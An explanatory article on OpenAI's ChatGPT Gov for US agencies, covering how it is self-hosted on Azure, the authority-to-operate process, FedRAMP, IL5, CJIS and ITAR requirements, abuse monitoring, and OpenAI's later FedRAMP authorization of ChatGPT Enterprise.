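# ChatGPT Gov: OpenAI's January 2025 version of ChatGPT for US government agencies

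## What OpenAI announced, and the rules agencies had to meet

On 28 January 2025, OpenAI announced ChatGPT Gov, a version of its ChatGPT chatbot for US government agencies. An agency licenses the software from OpenAI and runs it in its own account on Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service. Staff can then use OpenAI's models on material that is unclassified but still needs protection, such as health or police records. ChatGPT Gov looks like ChatGPT Enterprise, which OpenAI already sold to organizations. The main difference is that OpenAI hosts and runs ChatGPT Enterprise for the customer.

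OpenAI's launch post, *Introducing ChatGPT Gov* (2025), addressed US government agencies in general and listed two states and federal laboratories among existing ChatGPT users. An agency could install the product in either Azure's commercial cloud or Azure Government, Microsoft's separate cloud for government customers. NBC Bay Area reported that Felipe Millon, who led OpenAI's federal sales, expected agencies with sensitive data to benefit most, including those in defense, law enforcement and health care.

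OpenAI announced ChatGPT Gov before it was in general use. At a press briefing the day before the announcement, Millon said he could see customers testing ChatGPT Gov and having it live in their own environment "within a month", according to GovCIO Media's *OpenAI Eyes Fed Efficiency With ChatGPT Gov*. OpenAI was talking with several agencies about the tool, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Gov, hoping to further government ties*. But the government users OpenAI named in the launch post all used other versions of ChatGPT. OpenAI was still seeking a federal security authorization for ChatGPT Enterprise, and it was "evaluating" whether to offer ChatGPT Gov in the Azure regions that handle classified information.

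### The gap between the product and the data

Government staff were already using ChatGPT in January 2025, but much of their work involves information they may not paste into an outside company's website. With the consumer version, they generally had to keep to public information. ChatGPT Enterprise gave an organization more control over its accounts, but conversations still ran through a service operated by OpenAI. That service had no authorization from FedRAMP, the federal program that reviews the security of cloud services, so ChatGPT Enterprise was not yet accredited for use on nonpublic data, according to NBC Bay Area. Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, called FedRAMP a "long process" and would not give a date.

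An agency could run ChatGPT Gov in a cloud account it controlled and approve the software through its own procedures, without waiting for the outcome of OpenAI's application for the hosted product. OpenAI wrote that self-hosting would let agencies "more easily manage their own security, privacy, and compliance requirements", and that it believed the arrangement would speed up internal approval for sensitive data. These were the seller's predictions, and on launch day no agency had yet reported going through the process.

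### The authority to operate

This approval is called an authority to operate, or ATO. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes the government's technical security standards, defines it in its glossary entry *authorization to operate* as a senior federal official's management decision to let an information system run. In making that decision, the official explicitly accepts the risk the system brings to the agency's operations and assets, to individuals, to other organizations and to the nation. The official bases the decision on an agreed set of security and privacy controls, which are specific safeguards such as logging who opened a file.

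So OpenAI could supply software and evidence that made the official's decision easier, but it could not sell an agency an authority to operate, however secure its product was.

People often confuse this decision with FedRAMP authorization. In a request for comment on renaming its designations, FedRAMP said its authorization means only that it has packaged a provider's security information for agencies to use in deciding. It complained that vendors frequently mistook authorization for a government-wide permit, that federal employees often believed they could use any authorized service without their agency's oversight, and that some security officials adopted services without opening the package. An agency that wanted ChatGPT Gov therefore needed its own official to approve its use, whatever authorizations Microsoft's cloud already held.

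### The four frameworks in the launch post

OpenAI said self-hosting would help agencies manage four sets of rules: FedRAMP High, IL5, CJIS and ITAR. It called them "stringent cybersecurity frameworks", which describes the first three better than ITAR. The rules cover different data and apply to different people, and an agency might have to meet one or several.

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) sorts cloud services by how much harm would result if someone stole their data, altered it or made it unavailable. When ChatGPT Gov launched, FedRAMP used the levels described in its *Important Considerations*. Low covers services where a failure would have limited adverse effects on an agency's operations, assets or people. Moderate covers serious effects, such as significant operational damage, financial loss or harm to individuals short of death or physical injury.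 Nearly 80 percent of the services FedRAMP has certified are at this level. High covers severe or catastrophic effects and is usually used for law enforcement, emergency services, financial and health systems. It is the top level for unclassified data, which is why OpenAI singled it out in a pitch about sensitive records.

FedRAMP is mandatory for federal agencies, and it applies to cloud companies that want to sell to them. The only exemption is for a private cloud that serves a single organization and sits entirely inside federal facilities. For a private deployment on a commercial provider's infrastructure, the agency should apply FedRAMP's process and list of controls, but FedRAMP does not review the package, certify the service or list it on its marketplace, because no other agency would reuse it. A copy of ChatGPT Gov in one agency's Azure account appears to fit that description. If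 so, the agency had to meet FedRAMP's standards but did not have to wait for FedRAMP to certify the application.

By June 2026 FedRAMP had marked its page on the three impact levels as legacy material, and it now grants certifications in Classes A to D. It warns agencies not to treat the new classes as replacements for Low, Moderate and High. A class describes how much evidence a provider has committed to supply, while the impact level still describes the agency's own system. The agency still has to decide whether the service suits its use.

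IL5, or Impact Level 5, is one of the Defense Department's security levels for cloud services. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs much of the department's computing, describes the levels in its *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025). A new release of the guide came out two days after OpenAI's announcement. Level 2 is for unclassified information that needs no special control. Level 4 is for controlled unclassified information, which the government must protect even though it is not secret. Level 5 adds unclassified national security systems (roughly, those that serve intelligence, military command or weapons), and Level 6 covers information classified up to Secret. The department merged levels 1 and 3 into the levels above them.

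Cloud companies that want to host the department's data must comply with the guide, as must the defense organizations that put data in their clouds. According to Rice (2018), in *Cloud Computing Security Requirements Guide (CC SRG)*, a set of DISA slides on an earlier edition, every level required at least the FedRAMP Moderate controls. Level 5 added nine controls to those for Level 4 and limited the service to government customers, on infrastructure physically separate from non-federal systems. If that separation rule still held in 2025, a defense office with Level 5 data could hardly have used the commercial Azure option in OpenAI's launch post and would have needed Azure Government.

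The department first had to grant a cloud service a provisional authorization at the right level. The defense organization's authorizing official then had to issue an authority to operate for each application or use. This official also decides whether a given set of data belongs at Level 5, according to Microsoft's customer guidance.

CJIS stands for Criminal Justice Information Services, the FBI division that runs national databases of criminal histories, wanted persons and similar records. Version 6.0 of the FBI's *Criminal Justice Information Services (CJIS) Security Policy* (2024) appeared a month before ChatGPT Gov. The policy applies to every entity that has access to criminal justice information or operates systems that process, store or transmit it, including state and local police, agencies that run background checks for other purposes, and private contractors. It sets a minimum,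 and an agency may be stricter.

Under the policy, a criminal justice agency such as a police department remains responsible for managing and controlling the security of outside services, and cannot pass that responsibility to a supplier. Its powers include setting standards for who gets access and ending that access. A contracting agency must ensure that the contractor's employees submit fingerprints for a background check before they use the system. Each state also has a CJIS Systems Officer, who approves access to the FBI's systems and is responsible for their security in that state. By January 2025, the FBI had put many of the newer requirements into a grace period that runs to the end of September 2027, during which it does not sanction agencies over them.

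The State Department administers the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), a set of export controls. Companies that make, export or broker items on the United States Munitions List must register and get licenses for exports, according to *International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR)* (2025), an information sheet from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, for the small firms it funds. Violations can bring fines or prison.

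ITAR is relevant to a chatbot because it covers information as well as hardware. The regulation's online text, eCFR's *§ 120.33 Technical data*, defines technical data as information required to design, make, operate, repair or modify a defense article, such as blueprints, photographs, plans and instructions. The definition excludes general scientific and engineering principles taught in schools and anything in the public domain. Disclosing controlled technical data to a foreign national inside the United States also counts as an export, known as a "deemed export", according to University of Montana guidance.

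If an engineer pastes a repair manual for a missile launcher into a chatbot, export rules make it matter who can see the text and where it is stored. Under eCFR's *§ 120.54 Activities that are not exports, reexports, retransfers, or temporary imports*, sending technical data from one place in the United States to a US person elsewhere in the country is not an export. Nor is storing unclassified technical data with strong end-to-end encryption, provided that no third party has the means to decrypt it and the data stays out of a list of proscribed countries. The encryption provision seems a poor fit for a chatbot, because a language model has to work on decrypted text. That leaves controlling who has access and where, which is easier for an agency that runs its own copy of the application. The regulation contains no "ITAR-approved" rating that OpenAI or Microsoft could have earned on the agency's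 behalf.

### The week of the launch

OpenAI made the announcement eight days into Donald Trump's second term. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had attended the inauguration on 20 January and was at the White House the next day for the unveiling of Stargate, a plan by OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle to invest up to $500 billion in data centers and computing for AI. On 23 January Trump signed an executive order on removing barriers to American AI. He then called the latest chatbot from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, a "wake-up call" for American technology firms, according to Semafor's *OpenAI unveils ChatGPT for US government agencies* (2025).

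At a briefing on 27 January, OpenAI engineer Aaron Wilkowitz showed reporters how a new Trump administration employee might use ChatGPT Gov during a day at work. The imaginary employee signed in and had it draft a five-week plan for part of the job, then uploaded a photograph of the printed plan, covered in handwritten notes, for it to analyze. Wilkowitz then used it to write a memo summarizing the plan for the legal and compliance department, and to translate the memo into other languages. The demonstration showed that the product could do these ordinary office tasks, but did not test how well it did them.

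Weil told the reporters that ChatGPT Gov aligned with Trump's executive order and its emphasis on American leadership in AI. He said the DeepSeek news did not change OpenAI's product plans but showed "how important it is that the U.S. wins this race". Verdict reported that he also called federal use of ChatGPT critical to the country's lead in AI in a post on X.

SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Gov to accelerate government adoption of AI* (2025) described the launch as an attempt to "cozy up further" with the government. Two Democratic senators, Elizabeth Warren and Michael Bennet, had used similar words on 17 January in a letter to Altman and the heads of six other technology companies about million-dollar gifts to Trump's inaugural fund. They accused the donors of using the money to "cozy up to the incoming Trump administration" to avoid scrutiny, limit regulation and buy favor,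 according to *Warren, Bennet Question Big Tech CEOs on Million-Dollar Gifts to Trump's Inaugural Fund* (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2025). The senators pointed out that OpenAI was under investigation by the Federal Trade Commission over harm to consumers and by the Securities and Exchange Commission over misleading investors. They asked for answers by 31 January, though Axios's *OpenAI's Altman responds to Dem letter demanding he explain Trump donation* (2025) gave the deadline as 25 January.

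Altman replied on X the same day, "funny, they never sent me one of these for contributing to democrats". He added that the money was his own and that the questions confused him because his company had made no decision. His objection to the wording was fair. The senators acknowledged that the gift was personal but then asked when OpenAI had decided to make it and who in the company had taken part, according to The Hill's *Sam Altman claps back at Senate inquiry into Trump inaugural fund donation*. The Associated Press had reported it as a personal donation in December, in a story Fortune ran as *Sam Altman says Trump will 'lead our country into the age of AI'* (2024), although the headline there credited OpenAI. But a personal gift can also win favor for the giver's company, so Altman's reply did not resolve the senators' concern. An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios only that Altman expected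 Trump to lead the country through a pivotal moment for AI and looked forward to working with him.

The letter was about the donation and predated ChatGPT Gov by eleven days. At the briefing, though, a reporter asked whether the Trump administration had played a role in the product. Weil neither confirmed nor denied it. He said he had been in Washington for the inauguration and had "got to spend a lot of time with folks coming into the new administration", that the aim was for the United States to win in AI, and that "our interests are very aligned".

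FedRAMP was the most concrete shared interest that came up. Weil said Trump was looking at how to streamline the program, and that OpenAI was "very excited about that" while it moved as fast as it could through the existing process. A quicker FedRAMP would help any company trying to sell cloud software to the government, and agencies had their own reasons to want one. It would also remove the main obstacle to selling ChatGPT Enterprise for sensitive federal work. OpenAI therefore had a commercial stake in a decision the new administration was about to make, though none of this is evidence that the donation bought anything.

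## How ChatGPT Gov runs in an agency's own cloud

According to GovCIO Media, Millon told reporters at the January briefing that OpenAI delivers ChatGPT Gov as a set of container images. A container image packages an application with everything it needs to run, so a customer can start it on its own machines without installing the components separately.

The package contains a "containerized frontend application", according to OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform for FedRAMP*. A front end is the part of a program that people see and use. The agency hosts only this application, on computers that it rents from Microsoft. The language model runs separately in Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's cloud service for OpenAI's models. Some launch coverage blurred this distinction. GovCIO Media wrote that agencies could host the models "on premises", and Route Fifty's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT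 Gov for public sector use* (2025) called ChatGPT Gov a large language model.

### The path of a request

An employee in a benefits office might use ChatGPT Gov to get an English summary of a long medical report written in Spanish. The employee signs in through the agency's single sign-on, which lets staff use one work account for many applications. Administrators manage that connection from ChatGPT Gov's console. If the agency closes someone's work account, that person should also lose access to ChatGPT Gov.

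The employee uploads the report to the application in the agency's Azure account and types the request. The application sends the request, with material from the report, over an encrypted connection to a model that the agency has set up in Azure OpenAI. In Azure Government, the model runs in Arizona or Virginia. Microsoft's filters check both the prompt and the answer for harmful content. The application then displays the answer. OpenAI did not explain in its launch post how the application prepares a long file for the model, such as whether it sends the whole text or only the relevant passages.

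Microsoft's *Data, privacy, and security for Azure OpenAI Service* describes the models as "stateless," meaning that they store neither prompts nor answers. When the employee asks a follow-up question, the model therefore needs the earlier part of the conversation again, which other software must have saved.

OpenAI did not say where ChatGPT Gov keeps saved chats. In early 2025, no Azure OpenAI feature in Azure Government stored customer data at rest, according to Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Service and features in Azure Government*. Any chats saved there must therefore have been stored outside the model service, most likely in a database in the agency's own account. Microsoft has since introduced the Responses API, which lets applications call a model and also stores the message history. Microsoft says this history stays in the customer's part of Azure, but it is unclear whether ChatGPT Gov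 uses the API. Where the chats are stored determines who has to back them up, delete them on schedule and find them for a court or a records request.

### Who runs what, and who can see the data

The agency manages the application, the Azure account that hosts it and the list of people who may sign in. It can see its own settings and, presumably, any chats that the application stores in its account. Microsoft runs the cloud and the models, so its systems process every prompt and answer.

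OpenAI's position is less clear. Under the terms in force at launch, Microsoft promised that customers' prompts and answers would not be available to OpenAI or used to improve its models. It also said that Azure OpenAI did not interact with any service OpenAI operates. The current terms contain the same promises.

But those promises cover Microsoft's model service, not the OpenAI application through which people use it. OpenAI did not say in the launch post whether the application sends the company data such as crash reports or the number of active users. Vendors often collect this data, called telemetry, and it need not include the text of any chat. An agency can find out for itself, because it controls the application's network and can watch or block outgoing connections.

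In the launch post, OpenAI also gave no schedule for new versions and did not say how long it would keep fixing old ones. When OpenAI finds a flaw in ChatGPT Enterprise, it can fix the service for every customer at once. With ChatGPT Gov, the flaw presumably remains until someone at the agency installs a new image.

### What the application could do at launch

OpenAI said ChatGPT Gov had "many of the same features" as ChatGPT Enterprise and named the main ones. Staff could use GPT-4o, OpenAI's flagship model at the time, which worked with text and images. They could upload text and image files, and save conversations or share them within the agency's workspace. They could also build custom GPTs, which are versions of the chatbot set up for a particular job, and share them with colleagues. An administrative console let IT staff manage users, groups, custom GPTs and single sign-on. OpenAI did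 not say which ChatGPT Enterprise features it had left out.

An agency that chose Azure Government over the commercial cloud got fewer models. In February 2025, Microsoft listed GPT-4o (the original May 2024 version), a preview version of GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5 Turbo in both government regions. GPT-4o mini, a smaller model, was available only in the Arizona region. Microsoft listed no reasoning models, which work through a problem for longer before answering and tend to do better at science, coding and mathematics.

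Azure Government also did not support structured outputs, which force a model's answer into a fixed format that other software can read, or batch deployments, which process large numbers of requests in the background. Neither gap would have affected an employee asking for a summary. Customers in the commercial cloud could connect a model to their own documents and publish the result as a web application, but Microsoft did not support the publishing step in Azure Government. This may have helped OpenAI, because it gave agencies there more reason to want a finished chat application from someone else.

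Capacity was also limited. Through Microsoft's standard form, a government customer could request at most 300,000 tokens of GPT-4o use per minute. Tokens are the word fragments that models process, and 300,000 of them come to about 225,000 English words, or about 22 reports of 10,000 words each. That is plenty for one office, but a large department might have reached the limit at a busy hour. It could then have asked Microsoft about reserved capacity, which customers bought in advance by the month.

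### What Azure Government offers now

Microsoft has closed much of this gap. By July 2025 it had added o3-mini, a small reasoning model, and no longer listed structured outputs as missing. By April 2026, according to Microsoft, both government regions had GPT-5.1, GPT-4.1 and o3-mini alongside GPT-4o. In May, Microsoft still listed agents, batch jobs, web-app deployment and fine-tuning (training a model further on a customer's own examples) as unsupported. It added agents on 9 September 2026, along with three newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna, according to its *Advancing trusted AI innovation with Agents and new Azure OpenAI models* (2026).

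Agencies can access these models in Azure Government, but staff can't select a new model in ChatGPT Gov until the application supports it. In late November 2026, OpenAI still offered ChatGPT Gov on its government page as a self-hosted product that runs on Azure OpenAI, but it did not name the supported models.

Microsoft scheduled the last version of GPT-4o to retire from Azure Government on 1 October 2026 and suggested GPT-4.1 as the replacement. An agency whose copy of ChatGPT Gov still relied on GPT-4o, as in the launch configuration, would have had to connect it to another model by then or lose the chatbot. Microsoft says it warns the owners of affected accounts at least 30 days before a retirement, but the agency might need a new version of the application from OpenAI before it could switch models.

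### Who watches for misuse

OpenAI's usage policies apply to ChatGPT Gov as they do to its other services. The government technology reseller Carahsoft hosts a purchase agreement online that predates ChatGPT Gov but suggests how these policies might bind an agency. In it, the customer promises not to break the policies in force when the agreement starts, or let its users break them. Later material changes apply only if the customer agrees, though using a new service counts as agreeing. If ChatGPT Gov contracts have similar terms, two agencies could be working under different versions of the policies.

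Such a promise is hard for OpenAI to check when it cannot read the prompts. Microsoft has its own rules for Azure OpenAI and says it enforces them in stages in the commercial cloud. Classifiers first look for harmful text and images and score their severity. Other software looks for patterns over time, such as repeated attempts to get around a model's safeguards. Microsoft may then have an AI model review a sample of the flagged material, and an authorized employee may read it if the automated review's confidence is too low. If Microsoft confirms abuse, it emails the customer, who usually gets a chance to explain or fix the problem. Microsoft can suspend customers who do neither or whose abuse is severe or recurring.

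Human review requires Microsoft to keep some of the text, for up to 30 days according to an answer on Microsoft Q&A (2025), the company's support forum. That is awkward for agencies with police or health records, which can apply for an exemption. With an exemption, Microsoft doesn't store the prompts for review or let its employees read them, although automated checks may continue. Microsoft acknowledges that the exemption may make detection less accurate.

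Microsoft wrote in early 2025 that "not all features" of abuse monitoring were active in Azure Government. It made the customer responsible for "reasonable technical and operational measures" to detect and reduce misuse, and was still using the same wording in June 2026. Microsoft did not list the inactive features, but they probably included the collection of flagged prompts for human review, since Azure OpenAI stored no customer data in that cloud. Content filters stayed on by default, and an agency that needed different settings had to apply for them.

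Much of the monitoring in Azure Government falls to the agency. The filters can block a request for plainly harmful material, but they are much less useful against a harmless-looking request with an improper purpose, such as an officer asking for a summary of a former partner's police file. The agency is better placed than Microsoft to catch that, because it knows who the officer is and which cases they are working on. An agency that keeps and reviews its logs might supervise its staff more closely than Microsoft would.

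The arrangement is weakest when an agency's leadership approves a use that OpenAI's policies forbid, because the agency is also responsible for detecting breaches. OpenAI could still enforce the contract if it learned of the breach from a whistleblower, a journalist or an inspector general. But it would have little chance of discovering the breach from its own systems, because the product's main selling point, keeping the agency's data away from OpenAI, also limits what OpenAI can monitor.

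### Three outside concerns

In IT Brew's *OpenAI introduces ChatGPT Gov*, Luke Tenery, a partner at the consultancy StoneTurn, pointed to the type and volume of sensitive information that governments hold, from personnel files to the movements of senior officials. He told the reporter, Billy Hurley, that even mundane details can help a hostile state achieve something larger. Hurley gave the example of the security company BeyondTrust, which told the Treasury in December 2024 that a compromised key had exposed some of the department's workstations and documents.

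Self-hosting partly addresses this concern. A break-in at OpenAI's hosted service should not expose chats stored in an agency's own account, and breaking into one agency's copy does not give an intruder access to another's. But the application also encourages staff to gather material from many files in one place. The agency has to defend that collection, which becomes more valuable to an attacker as staff find the application more useful. The Treasury breach came through a supplier, and an agency running ChatGPT Gov depends on two, OpenAI for the application and Microsoft for the cloud.

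In Government Technology's *New ChatGPT Gov Enables Use of Non-Publicly Available Data*, Emily Royall, a senior IT manager for the city of San Antonio, called for clear documentation of the product's performance and potential risks. She encouraged OpenAI to fill in the GovAI Coalition's AI FactSheet, which sets out the basic information agencies need to evaluate an AI product. Royall was a board member of the coalition, a group of public agencies that had been developing the FactSheet as a standard for vendors since at least 2023 (Government AI Coalition, 2023).

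OpenAI does not appear to have published a completed FactSheet for ChatGPT Gov, though it may have given one to individual customers. The launch post leaves gaps on telemetry, updates and chat storage, which suggests that Royall's request was reasonable. Agencies can supply some of the missing detail. Treasury requires a privacy assessment for any system that handles personal information, and in February 2026 it completed its *Privacy and Civil Liberties Impact Assessment for the Treasury ChatGPT Enterprise*. That assessment covers ChatGPT Enterprise, which OpenAI hosts, and no agency seems to have published an equivalent for ChatGPT Gov.

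Royall also said agencies would want to know how ChatGPT Gov's risks compared with those of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant several of them were already testing. She noted that Copilot used OpenAI's models without exposing agency data to OpenAI. Microsoft makes the same promise about Azure OpenAI, so the two products differ less on this point than her comment might suggest. But an agency using ChatGPT Gov also has to trust an application that OpenAI wrote.

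The larger difference is where each product gets its information. Copilot can draw on the emails, calendars, chats, meetings and documents that a user already has permission to open, according to Microsoft's *Build your own M365 Copilot DPIA* (2025), a guide to assessing its privacy risks. If an agency has set permissions too loosely, Copilot can show employees files they shouldn't have access to. ChatGPT Gov, as OpenAI described it at launch, works from what staff type or upload. That limits what it can reach, but it also creates copies, so an employee who shares a chat about a restricted report may pass its contents to colleagues who can't open the report itself.

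Chester Leung, a co-founder of the software company Opaque, argued that AI systems should be "verifiably secure" before they handle private information, much as government employees undergo background checks. Opaque sells technology for such verification, so Leung had a commercial interest in this standard. The standard is still useful, and ChatGPT Gov meets only part of it. An agency can scan the container images for known flaws and record where the application sends data. If Microsoft has exempted the agency from having its prompts stored for human review, the agency can confirm this by checking that "ContentLogging" is set to "false" in its Azure settings. The agency cannot inspect the systems on which Microsoft runs the model, and it has to rely on Microsoft's contract and outside audits for the promise that OpenAI cannot access its prompts.

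## Security authorizations: inherited, sought and granted

Outside reviews of Microsoft's cloud were also the main reason OpenAI expected agencies to approve ChatGPT Gov quickly. At the January briefing, Weil said the product could "inherit all the security and compliance work that's already happened" because it ran in the customer's own environment, according to GovCIO Media. Control inheritance is common in government security. An agency that builds on a service others have already reviewed can count that service's safeguards, or controls, toward its own approval, and then has to assess only what it has added and how it has configured everything.

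Microsoft had the relevant approvals before OpenAI announced the product. Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI, including GPT-4o, Approved as a Service within the FedRAMP High* (12 August 2024) reported that Azure Government's FedRAMP High authorization now covered Azure OpenAI, including GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT Gov used at launch. By 3 September, DISA had also approved the service in Azure Government for IL4 and IL5. Microsoft had announced a FedRAMP High authorization for Azure OpenAI in its commercial cloud in August 2023, so a civilian agency that needed FedRAMP High could build on either cloud.

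### What a health agency would inherit

If a federal health agency installed ChatGPT Gov in Azure Government so that caseworkers could summarize patients' complaints, the security work might divide roughly as the table shows. The real split would depend on which Azure services the agency used and how it configured them.

| Safeguard | Status | What the health agency still has to do |
|---|---|---|
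| Guards, locks, power and fire protection at the data center | Inherited from Microsoft | Read Microsoft's security documents |
| Destruction of old disks | Inherited from Microsoft | Read Microsoft's security documents |
| Maintenance of the servers that run the model | Inherited from Microsoft | Confirm that the authorization covers the model it uses |
| Sign-in | Shared | Require a second proof of identity and close the accounts of staff who leave |
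| Encryption | Shared | Choose the settings and control who can use the keys |
| Activity logs | Shared | Turn them on, keep them and read them |
| Response to a break-in | Shared | Investigate its own accounts and notify patients |
| Security of the ChatGPT Gov application | Agency's own | Test the container images and install OpenAI's fixes |
| Access to patient records | Agency's own | Decide which staff may upload which records |
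| Accuracy of summaries | Agency's own | Train caseworkers to check them against the original |

Inheritance saves the agency a lot of work, because it could hardly inspect Microsoft's data centers itself. But Weil overstated the benefit by saying "all", because the Azure reviews did not examine OpenAI's application. They would not have caught, for example, a bug in ChatGPT Gov that let one caseworker open another's saved chats. The agency would have to find that bug in its own testing or rely on OpenAI's testing.

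Each agency still had to meet the requirements of the four frameworks named in the launch post, since ChatGPT Gov did not gain certification under them through inherited authorizations. A police department, for example, would still have to arrange fingerprint checks for contractors with access to criminal records.

An agency that inherits a control also inherits any mistake in the earlier review. *Federal Cyber Experts Thought Microsoft’s Cloud Was “a Pile of Shit”* (Dudley and Burke, 2026) reported that FedRAMP had authorized GCC High, another Microsoft cloud product for sensitive government data, despite years of concerns about its security. An internal government report from late 2024 cited a "lack of proper detailed security documentation" and said reviewers lacked confidence in assessing the system's overall security. FedRAMP also relies partly on outside assessors whom the cloud companies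 hire and pay. These problems give an agency reason to read Microsoft's documents before accepting the result of an earlier review, although GCC High is a different product from Azure OpenAI and its case is not evidence that the review behind ChatGPT Gov was poor.

### Which product was in the FedRAMP process

Reports from the same briefing differed on which product OpenAI had submitted to FedRAMP. Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT Gov for federal agency use* reported that ChatGPT Gov "itself" was going through the process. NBC Bay Area (carrying CNBC's report) and GovCIO Media both said it was ChatGPT Enterprise.

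The second account is almost certainly right. In the launch post, OpenAI said it was working toward FedRAMP Moderate and High for its "fully managed" product, ChatGPT Enterprise, and mentioned no application for ChatGPT Gov. Nextgov/FCW may have conflated two of Millon's remarks. He said ChatGPT Gov would be available in the "near future" and hoped ChatGPT Enterprise would get through FedRAMP "at some point in the near future".

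The distinction matters because Futurism's launch coverage objected that OpenAI was inviting agencies to put sensitive information into ChatGPT Gov before ChatGPT Enterprise had finished its accreditation, and called this a "shaky foundation". Futurism's inference that ChatGPT Gov depended on ChatGPT Enterprise was understandable, since CNBC had written that ChatGPT Enterprise "underpins" ChatGPT Gov.

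But the two products are hosted differently, though they share an interface and many features. FedRAMP's review of ChatGPT Enterprise was about whether OpenAI could safely hold and process government data on systems it ran. With ChatGPT Gov, the data goes to the agency's Azure account and to Azure OpenAI, which already had FedRAMP High authorization. ChatGPT Gov's data hosting therefore had stronger authorization than Futurism suggested.

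The objection still partly applies to the application. OpenAI wrote it, and in January 2025 FedRAMP had not finished reviewing how OpenAI secured its hosted product. An agency therefore had less independent evidence about OpenAI as a supplier than about Microsoft. It could make up for that by testing the application thoroughly, but this would use up some of the time that inheritance was supposed to save.

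### The hosted product's route to FedRAMP Moderate

OpenAI's application for FedRAMP Moderate was already under way in August 2024. The company had sought help from the US Agency for International Development (USAID), a ChatGPT Enterprise customer. Under the traditional process, a cloud company generally needed a federal agency to sponsor it. The Trump administration dismantled USAID during 2025. OpenAI does not appear to have said whether this delayed its application.

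In March 2025, the General Services Administration (GSA), the agency that houses FedRAMP, announced a faster approval process, FedRAMP 20x. GSA said the existing process could take "months or even years" and promised to cut this to weeks for most cloud services. Simple, low-impact services would no longer need a sponsor. The first pilot opened soon afterward, and FedRAMP said in April that services completing it would get a 12-month Low authorization and priority for Moderate authorization in the next phase.

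FedRAMP 20x changed the kind of evidence that companies had to provide. Previously, they had to document and explain by hand how they met every control, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP 20x Initiative Promises Major Changes for Federal Cloud Service Providers* (2025). The new process aimed to automate the checking of at least 80 percent of the requirements. It replaced the checklist of controls with Key Security Indicators, which FedRAMP described as "straightforward, measurable and comparable translations of traditional controls", according to the law firm Latham & Watkins' *GSA Announces Initiative to Revamp FedRAMP* (2025).

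For example, one rule requires administrators to use a second proof of identity when they sign in. Under the old process, a company might write a paragraph explaining its policy and attach screenshots. Under 20x, software could query the company's sign-in system, report how many administrator accounts lack the protection, and repeat the check the next day. The automated check is harder to fake than a written description, and it shows whether the safeguard still works after the review.

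It is less useful for things that are hard to count. An agency can know that every administrator has a second proof of identity without knowing whether instructions hidden in an uploaded file could manipulate the chatbot. Agencies also had to make more of these judgments alone. FedRAMP's office used to review security packages after an agency had reviewed them, but Latham & Watkins reported that the office would stop doing so after March 2025.

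On 12 August 2025, according to GSA, a council of federal chief information officers "urgently requested" that FedRAMP prioritize chatbots designed for routine use by federal workers. FedRAMP agreed, and GSA acknowledged that the focus on AI would affect the timelines of FedRAMP's other projects. To qualify, a company had to either show demand from at least five major agencies or have the council's recommendation. It also had to guarantee the separation of customers' data and be able to meet the 20x requirements within two months. FedRAMP put ChatGPT Enterprise first on its list and planned to complete its Low authorization by early November. During 2025 the product also had "in process" status, which meant that a review was under way but FedRAMP had not approved it.

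The November target slipped, and GSA's *AI in Action* (2025) said in a post dated 31 December that the first three Low authorizations under the AI priority scheme were due in January. FedRAMP's marketplace entry for OpenAI's product gives the certification date as 9 January 2026 but labels the certification "Class C (Moderate)". OpenAI did not announce Moderate authorization until 27 April.

FedRAMP most likely certified the product at Low in January and raised the level later without changing the date. That would fit GSA's forecast, and FedRAMP's *Gemini for Government* entry shows that Google's rival product got its Low certification on 21 January. The January date may also explain why Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* (2026) said a government version of ChatGPT first received FedRAMP certification in January 2025. OpenAI announced ChatGPT Gov that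 month, but FedRAMP did not certify any version of ChatGPT then. The article may have confused the two products or got the year wrong.

In its April 2026 announcement, OpenAI said the Moderate authorization covered ChatGPT Enterprise and its API platform, which lets an agency's own software call OpenAI's models. The authorization came about 20 months after the August 2024 application and 13 months after the announcement of 20x. That was much longer than "weeks", though FedRAMP was still building the new process while OpenAI went through it.

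OpenAI's certification is also a pilot. *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification* (Will, 2026) reported in November 2026 that FedRAMP had opened the full 20x process under new consolidated rules that summer, and that the AI search company Perplexity had earned the first Class C certification under them. OpenAI was one of about a dozen companies with pilot certifications in that class. FedRAMP said agencies were already using pilot products widely, but that it lacked the data to show this in its marketplace. The single authorization on OpenAI's marketplace entry is therefore a poor guide to how many agencies use the product.

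### What ChatGPT FedRAMP offers

OpenAI sells the authorized configuration of ChatGPT Enterprise as ChatGPT FedRAMP, which has tighter restrictions on access and features than the ordinary version. OpenAI does not train models on customers' data, and the retention rules are the same as in ChatGPT Enterprise.

The product improved quickly in autumn 2026. In October, OpenAI supported only a command-line version of Codex, its coding agent, for most desktop customers, while the full desktop app was in limited rollout. By late November, the desktop version also had projects, automations, a Work mode and native plug-ins, according to a newer edition of the same OpenAI help page. In a web browser, though, staff could use only the basic Chat mode.

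Several gaps remained in November. Web search used OpenAI's stored copies of pages, so an employee checking a regulation changed that morning might get the old text. The API had OpenAI's flagship GPT models but not its specialized models for images, speech, transcription or life science. Staff had to sign in through a browser on an iPhone. An agency moving from ordinary ChatGPT Enterprise could bring over its conversations but not the attached files. Links to those files might still appear in a chat, but they would not work.

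For work at the Moderate level, ChatGPT FedRAMP weakened the main argument for ChatGPT Gov. An agency using ChatGPT FedRAMP can reuse FedRAMP's review of both the application and its hosting, whereas an agency using ChatGPT Gov has to do its own assessment of the application. New models can also arrive sooner on ChatGPT FedRAMP. OpenAI told Nextgov/FCW that it made GPT-5.6 available to federal customers one day after the public release on 9 July 2026. Azure Government customers waited two months longer.

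### FedRAMP High, IL5 and Amazon's cloud

OpenAI has not reached FedRAMP High for the hosted product, the other goal it set in January 2025. As of Will's November 2026 report, nobody had received a 20x certification in Class D, the class closest to the old High level.

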